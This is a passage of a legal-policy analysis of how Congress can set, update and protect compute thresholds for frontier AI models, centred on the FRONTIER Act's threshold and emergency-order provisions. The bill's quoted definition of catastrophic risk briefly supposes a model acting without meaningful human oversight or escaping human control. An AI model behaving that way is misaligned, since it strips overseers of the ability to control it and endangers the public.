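Congress can also write a number into the law and let the agency replace it. The Superfund law of 1980 requires companies to report spills of hazardous substances above a certain quantity. For most substances, that quantity is one pound until the EPA sets another by regulation. When the EPA listed PFOA and PFOS in 2024, the one-pound figure applied automatically, so the agency did not have to justify a number of its own.

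An AI law could set a default threshold of 10^26 operations that applies until an agency adopts a different one. If a court vacated the agency's replacement, the default would normally return, though the law should state this explicitly. A poor default could stay in place for years if the agency finds a new number too difficult to defend.

A rebuttable presumption goes further by making the company prove that it is an exception. The EU's AI Act has one for models trained with more than 10^25 operations. The Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act of 2021, a strict American example, requires customs officials to presume that goods from China's Xinjiang region involve forced labor unless the importer shows otherwise by clear and convincing evidence. In *Usery v. Turner Elkhorn Mining* (1976), the Supreme Court upheld a presumption that miners with black lung disease and at least ten years in coal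 mines got the disease from that work. The Court required only a rational connection between the proven fact and the presumed one. More training compute tends to make models more capable, so an AI presumption based on compute should pass that test.

A presumption is hard for a company to rebut when doing so requires proving a negative. A developer can show that its model failed a thousand attempts to write working malware, but not that nobody will ever find a prompt that succeeds. A fair statute would therefore specify what counts as a rebuttal, such as a score below a stated level on published tests run by an independent laboratory.

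### Findings, methods and evidence

A statute can require the agency to make a written finding and to use test methods it has published in advance. Federal energy law does this for household appliances. The Energy Department's test procedures must be reasonably designed to measure energy use in a representative cycle of use, and must not be unduly burdensome. For AI, a similar requirement that tests reflect representative use would address many of the objections that led the court to reject the leaching test in *Columbia Falls*, because the agency would have to show beforehand that its method resembled real use.

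A published method also binds the agency, as it did when MetLife held the Financial Stability Oversight Council to its own guidance. Developers can also train models to do well on a published test. And the methods may not be ready. In a critique of OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the most important requirements, including evaluations for severe risks, depend on methods that do not yet exist. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would have federal agencies publish AI hazard levels within six months, modeled on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear hazards and the biosafety levels for laboratories. Six months seems optimistic if officials still have to invent the measurements. If an agency missed the deadline or published a weak scale, the first challenger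 would have an easy argument.

Congress can also tell courts to accept findings supported by substantial evidence, as the workplace safety law of 1970 does, but such a clause can make findings easier to overturn. The Toxic Substances Control Act used a substantial-evidence test when the EPA banned most uses of asbestos in 1989, after ten years of work. In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the Fifth Circuit treated this test as stricter than ordinary arbitrary-and-capricious review and vacated most of the ban. The D.C. Circuit had held in 1984, in an opinion by then-Judge Antonin Scalia, that the two tests require the same amount of factual support. The clause would therefore add little in the D.C. Circuit and might hurt the agency in the Fifth Circuit. An agency would probably gain more from a sentence allowing it to act on incomplete evidence when the possible harm is severe, like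 the wording that helped the EPA in *Ethyl*.

### One court and a short deadline

The Clean Air Act requires challenges to national rules to be filed directly in the D.C. Circuit, generally within 60 days. A company that misses the deadline cannot challenge the rule later as a defense in an enforcement case, although grounds that arise after the deadline start another 60-day period. Similar wording in an AI law would prevent conflicting rulings from several trial courts. It would also bar the late suits that *Corner Post* allows and the late challenges in enforcement cases that *McLaughlin* allows when a statute does not preclude them.

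Such limits can be unfair to a company that did not exist, or had no reason to sue, when the deadline passed. In *Adamo Wrecking v. United States* (1978), the government charged a demolition company with breaking an asbestos rule after the deadline for challenging the rule (then 30 days) had passed. The Supreme Court still let the company argue that the rule was not an "emission standard", the only kind of rule the time limit protected. Justice Lewis Powell doubted that 30 days' notice in the Federal Register was fair to small contractors. An AI law could avoid much of this problem by giving each developer 60 days to sue after its first model crosses the threshold.

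Sending every challenge to a single court also has a less obvious drawback. If that court misreads the statute early on, its reading binds everyone, and there will be no disagreement among appeals courts to prompt Supreme Court review.

### Keeping the threshold current

Drug law has the best precedent for fast updates. The government can restrict a new street drug for two years, with a possible one-year extension, if necessary to avoid an "imminent hazard to the public safety". It must give 30 days' notice, but it can act before completing the eight-factor review normally required. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld this power in *Touby v. United States* (1991). The law bars judicial review of temporary orders, but the Court read it as letting defendants challenge an order at their criminal trials.

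Temporary measures tend to last, and an emergency AI threshold could too, partly because few officials would want to be responsible for lifting it. In February 2018, the government issued an emergency order restricting chemical relatives of fentanyl. Congress kept extending it, then made the restriction permanent in July 2025.

Automatic adjustment is simpler. The federal merger law raises its reporting thresholds every year in line with national income, and an AI law could tie a compute threshold to published estimates of algorithmic progress. As the Texas overtime ruling suggests, Congress should authorize this expressly. However, a formula would keep adjusting the compute threshold even after compute had stopped tracking capability. If an agency instead changes the threshold through ordinary rulemaking, Congress can cancel the rule under the Congressional Review Act by a simple majority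 in each chamber, with the president's signature. The agency then cannot reissue the rule in substantially the same form without new legislation.

Finally, the agency can recommend a threshold and leave Congress to enact it, as the state AI laws do. That puts the threshold beyond APA review, but Congress may do nothing for years. The base-closure law of 1990 avoided this delay. A commission listed military bases to close, the president accepted or rejected the whole list, and the closures went ahead unless Congress passed a resolution against them within 45 days. In *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), the Supreme Court held that courts could not review the president's decision under the APA. Congress could create a similar process for AI thresholds, though it would remove nearly all judicial review of a choice that may rest on disputed science.

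### Restoring deference, and the case against insulation

Congress could bring *Chevron* back by amending the APA, because *Loper Bright* is an interpretation of that act. Senator Elizabeth Warren proposed this in July 2024 in the Stop Corporate Capture Act, which did not pass. A year earlier, the House had passed the Separation of Powers Restoration Act, which would have done the opposite by requiring judges to decide legal questions afresh, but the Senate did not pass it.

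Congress could also set the level of deference for a single law. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires courts to weigh a bank regulator's view on whether federal law displaces state consumer law much as they would under *Skidmore*. An AI statute could require more deference than that, but no court appears to have decided since *Loper Bright* whether such a requirement would be constitutional. Expressly authorizing the agency to define the key terms would give it most of the same benefit with less risk.

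Many of these tools protect bad findings as well as good ones. In 2026 a California judge found that the Defense Department had punished Anthropic for its public criticism. She could make that finding only because she had the power to look behind the department's stated reasons. Officials who know that no court will examine their evidence have less reason to gather it carefully. Safety groups also have reason to worry, because a clause that shields a strict threshold also shields a decision to loosen it.

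Supporters of insulating capability findings from judicial review can argue that delay is dangerous in an emergency. If a developer is about to publish a model that could help kill thousands of people, a correct ruling six months later is useless. But that danger does not justify removing review permanently or hiding the agency's evidence from the company.

An express power to define preserves more accountability than a bar on review, because a court can still reject an unreasonable definition. Shielding a general threshold from review also seems safer than shielding a finding about one company, because officials cannot easily use an industry-wide number to retaliate against one firm. The FRONTIER Act does roughly the reverse, giving findings about individual companies more protection than general thresholds.

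### The FRONTIER Act's threshold

Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-CA) and Lori Trahan (D-MA) introduced the bill as H.R. 9925 on July 23, 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed it before House committees in September, and it appears not to have passed either chamber since. Trahan announced revisions on November 19, so the version that reaches a vote may differ from the July text.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Every developer of such a model would have to publish a report on it. Developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and had over $50 million in revenue would also have to publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit. Those that have spent at least $10 billion and had over $5 billion in revenue would have to hire private assessors licensed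 by the government.

Section 3(f) lets a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise these thresholds by regulation. The official must set each one at the level he or she determines is "best calculated" to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leave out the rest. The word "determines" helps the agency because it signals that Congress wants the official to make that judgment. The bill also lists factors to consider, including better algorithms, cheaper hardware and inflation.

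But the official can only raise the compute threshold, not lower it or add a capability test. If better algorithms make a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations dangerous, Congress would have to change the law. This limit fits poorly with the list of factors, which includes better algorithms, because they are mainly a reason to lower a compute threshold.

The definitions have a related flaw. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a risk from a frontier model, and a frontier model as one above the compute threshold. A smaller model therefore cannot present a "catastrophic risk" in the bill's sense, however dangerous it is.

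Allowing an agency to raise the compute threshold but not lower it assures small developers that no official can bring them under the law by changing the number, and it leaves any expansion of the law's coverage to elected lawmakers. Those aims are reasonable, but they conflict with the instruction to cover all models that present catastrophic risk.

The bill says the official "may" increase a threshold but "shall" set it at the best-calculated level, and developers could exploit the conflict. A developer whose harmless model is just above 10^26 operations could argue that the official must raise the threshold, and a judge would decide without deference which word controls. The official must also publish a decision every two years on whether an increase is warranted, and developers could challenge each one.

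The drafting errors are probably less serious. Section 3(f) refers to subsections (k), (l), (o) and (v) of the definitions, but the definitions are numbered. The letters match the 11th, 12th, 15th and 22nd definitions, which are the right ones, so a court would very likely correct the mistake. In *U.S. National Bank of Oregon v. Independent Insurance Agents* (1993), the Supreme Court corrected misplaced quotation marks that would have changed a statute's meaning.

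Two other slips are harder to dismiss:

- The official must consider the effect on companies "subject to sections 5 and 6". Section 6 only explains that larger developers must also meet the smaller ones' duties, while the main transparency duties are in section 4. A company could argue over whether their cost counts.
- The bill defines an affiliate as a company that controls another "through an intermediary", or is linked to it in similar indirect ways. Read literally, that leaves out a subsidiary that a developer owns directly. A company could try to stay below the spending threshold by putting its research budget in one.

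A developer could also challenge the Under Secretary's appointment by arguing that someone who writes binding rules for a whole industry needs Senate confirmation. The bill lets the Secretary of Commerce make the appointment, and *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* points out that a single line in the definitions establishes the post. The challenge would probably fail, since in *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (2025) the Supreme Court allowed a cabinet secretary to appoint members of a health panel because the secretary could remove them and review their recommendations. A few sentences giving the Secretary of Commerce the same control over the Under Secretary would remove most of the doubt.

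The bill also sets no special court or deadline for challenges to a threshold rule, so trial courts could issue conflicting rulings and challengers could bring the late challenges that *Corner Post* and *McLaughlin* allow.

A stronger section 3(f) would let the official raise, lower or replace the compute threshold, define catastrophic risk without referring to that threshold, and keep 10^26 as the fallback. It would require challengers to file in one appeals court within 60 days, and would give developers that cross the threshold later a new 60-day period. The power to lower the threshold would probably lose the bill some votes.

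### Emergency orders under section 8

Section 8 lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary must put the finding in writing, with its factual basis and main reasons.

If the Secretary has published test methods "bearing on the finding", a technical assessment must apply them first. But the bill doesn't require the Secretary to publish any, and an official who publishes none keeps more discretion. The bill would be stronger if it set a deadline for publishing methods and let the Secretary depart from them for stated reasons.

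Every case begins with a provisional order, which requires a preliminary determination but no technical assessment. The company normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem before the order is issued. If the danger is too imminent for that, the Secretary must explain why in writing, which fits the D.C. Circuit's requirement in *Hesai* of a specific reason to delay notice.

If the company waits as long as it can before asking for a hearing, the process looks like this:

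| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The Secretary serves a provisional order, which takes effect at once |
| 10 | Last day for the company to request a hearing |
| 40 | Last day for the Secretary to hold the hearing and decide |
| 45 | The provisional order expires unless a final order has replaced it |
| About 130 to 135 | The final order expires after 90 days unless the Secretary renews it on a new finding |

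These deadlines could leave the government with no order in effect even if the model is still dangerous. The Secretary can issue a final order only while the provisional order is in effect and, if the company has asked for a hearing, only after deciding the request. If that decision comes on day 46, the provisional order has already expired and the Secretary can no longer issue a final one. The Secretary also could not issue another provisional order without materially different facts.

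At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill does not define the phrase, but federal purchasing rules use it for suspending contractors and define it as enough information to support a reasonable belief. That is a lower standard than most civil cases require. The company must receive "all information on which the Secretary relied", with no exception for classified material. The government would presumably claim an implied exception for secret tests, so Congress would do better to write one into the statute and have a judge review those tests privately.

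The bill bars most judicial review of provisional orders. It preserves claims that section 8 itself, or the Secretary's structure or authority under the act, violates the Constitution, but it does not clearly preserve a claim that a particular order punished a company for its speech. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court required clear wording before it would read a law as barring constitutional claims, so a judge might still hear that claim. But if the Secretary let a provisional order expire without issuing a final one, a court might never review it under the APA's ordinary tests. The export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models in June 2026 lasted less than three weeks, so a provisional order could do the same damage and end before any hearing.

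After a final order, the company can sue only in the federal trial court in Washington, D.C., which must set a schedule within ten days and expedite the case. The judge may set the order aside if it is arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. The bill does not mention the substantial evidence standard, but this should matter little in that court.

The bill's limit on early relief matters more. The judge may suspend a final order only after determining that it is unlawful; finding that the company is likely to win is not enough. A company with a strong case might therefore wait most of the 90 days for relief, although it can challenge each renewal as a new order.

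The company cannot contest a final order's validity when the government sues to enforce it. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10 million per day, and a willful violation can bring up to ten years in prison. A defendant prosecuted for violating a provisional order could cite *Touby* and ask to challenge the order at trial, since no earlier review was available.

Section 8 would also restrain the government by making itself the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could not use export law, which is exempt from APA review, for that purpose. They could still cite a different reason, such as keeping technology from a foreign rival, and a judge would have to decide whether catastrophic risk was a substantial part of their real reason.

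### Which words would a judge still interpret?

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes the Under Secretary's rulemaking power as "narrow". This power covers safety frameworks, the licensing of assessors, procedures, thresholds and the meaning of a "substantial modification". It does not cover the meaning of "catastrophic risk", which every emergency order depends on. The bill defines that as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with certain weapons, committing certain harmful acts without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control.

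A court would probably divide the questions like this:

| Question | Likely review |
|---|---|
| Does "imminent" describe the risk or the harm? | The judge decides independently |
| Are a thousand attacks with the same malware a "single incident"? | The judge decides independently |
| What makes help "not publicly available"? | The judge decides independently |
| Which changes to a model are a "substantial modification"? | Deferential, if the Under Secretary stays within the bill's definition |
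| Where should a raised compute threshold sit? | Deferential, within the limits of section 3(f) |
| Can this model write malware that would cause $1 billion in damage? | Deferential review of the evidence |

The meaning of "imminent" could decide many cases. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. The Secretary could say that a model already on sale poses a present risk even if the first attack is two years away. The company would answer that this reading covers almost any dangerous model and makes the word "imminent" redundant. The Secretary's reading is closer to the literal definition, but the company's is more consistent with Congress's decision to label the power an emergency power.

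Suppose the Secretary finds that a model lets amateurs write ransomware, and that 5,000 attacks on small firms would cost $1.2 billion. A judge would probably accept a well-supported estimate of the damage. But if the judge read "single incident" to mean one attack, the order would fail no matter how good the evidence was. Congress could prevent this by letting an official define the term, or by adding that related attacks using the same model count together.

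The Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* argues that recent emergency proposals in Congress and California have undefined triggers. That criticism is only partly fair to the FRONTIER Act, which gives numbers for deaths and damage but no number for how likely the harm must be, and does not say how soon it must be expected.

### How other federal proposals compare

Congress has considered several other ways to divide these decisions. One was the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, a Senate bill from December 2024 that would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office to oversee advanced models, chips and cloud computing. The bill gives the office its own section, which would have made it clearer who was in charge than the FRONTIER Act's single line does.

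The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938, would require advanced systems to be tested before the government decides how to regulate them. According to the text on Congress.wiki, officials would use the test results to recommend standards, certification and licensing requirements. A later licensing law would rest on better evidence, but developers would not need a license in the meantime.

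An expiry date in the statute forces Congress to revisit an aging threshold, but the duties end if Congress cannot agree on a replacement. The FRONTIER Act's predecessor was Obernolte and Trahan's Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026. Two of its main sections on frontier models would have expired after three years, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The FRONTIER Act has no expiry date.

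Preemption of state law affects what happens if a court rejects a federal rule. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed but judged it harmful on balance because it displaced so many state laws. The FRONTIER Act bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in areas such as safety reports and audits, and its sponsors' summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. If a court vacated the federal minimum requirements for safety frameworks, those state laws would apparently remain blocked. Congress could instead let state law apply until the agency issued a valid replacement. California could also argue that its law is not "new" because it took effect in January 2026, and a judge would decide that question without deferring to the agency.

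A bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran takes the opposite approach to the compute threshold. It would require the most powerful models to have a "kill switch" and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns in certain emergencies. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would decide which companies, models and incidents the law covers. The agency could replace an outdated threshold far more easily than the FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary, but it would need clear criteria from Congress because defying a shutdown order could cost a company up to $20 million a day.

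The SAFE AI Act is still only an outline, released by Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer on November 19. Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes a bill with civil penalties, due process and emergency authority over models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the bill would let states adopt stronger protections, so a court ruling against the federal agency would leave less unregulated. The sponsors have not yet published the wording that would determine whether findings under the act survive challenge, especially the wording on who may define that danger.

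Several other proposals have made little visible progress. The American AI Security Act was introduced on September 18, according to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026). The Office of Rep. Whitesides describes a bill that would have a federal center track how far AI systems can develop their successors, which could give a later agency evidence for a threshold. Any of these bills that Congress does not enact before its current term ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and the sponsors will have to reintroduce them.
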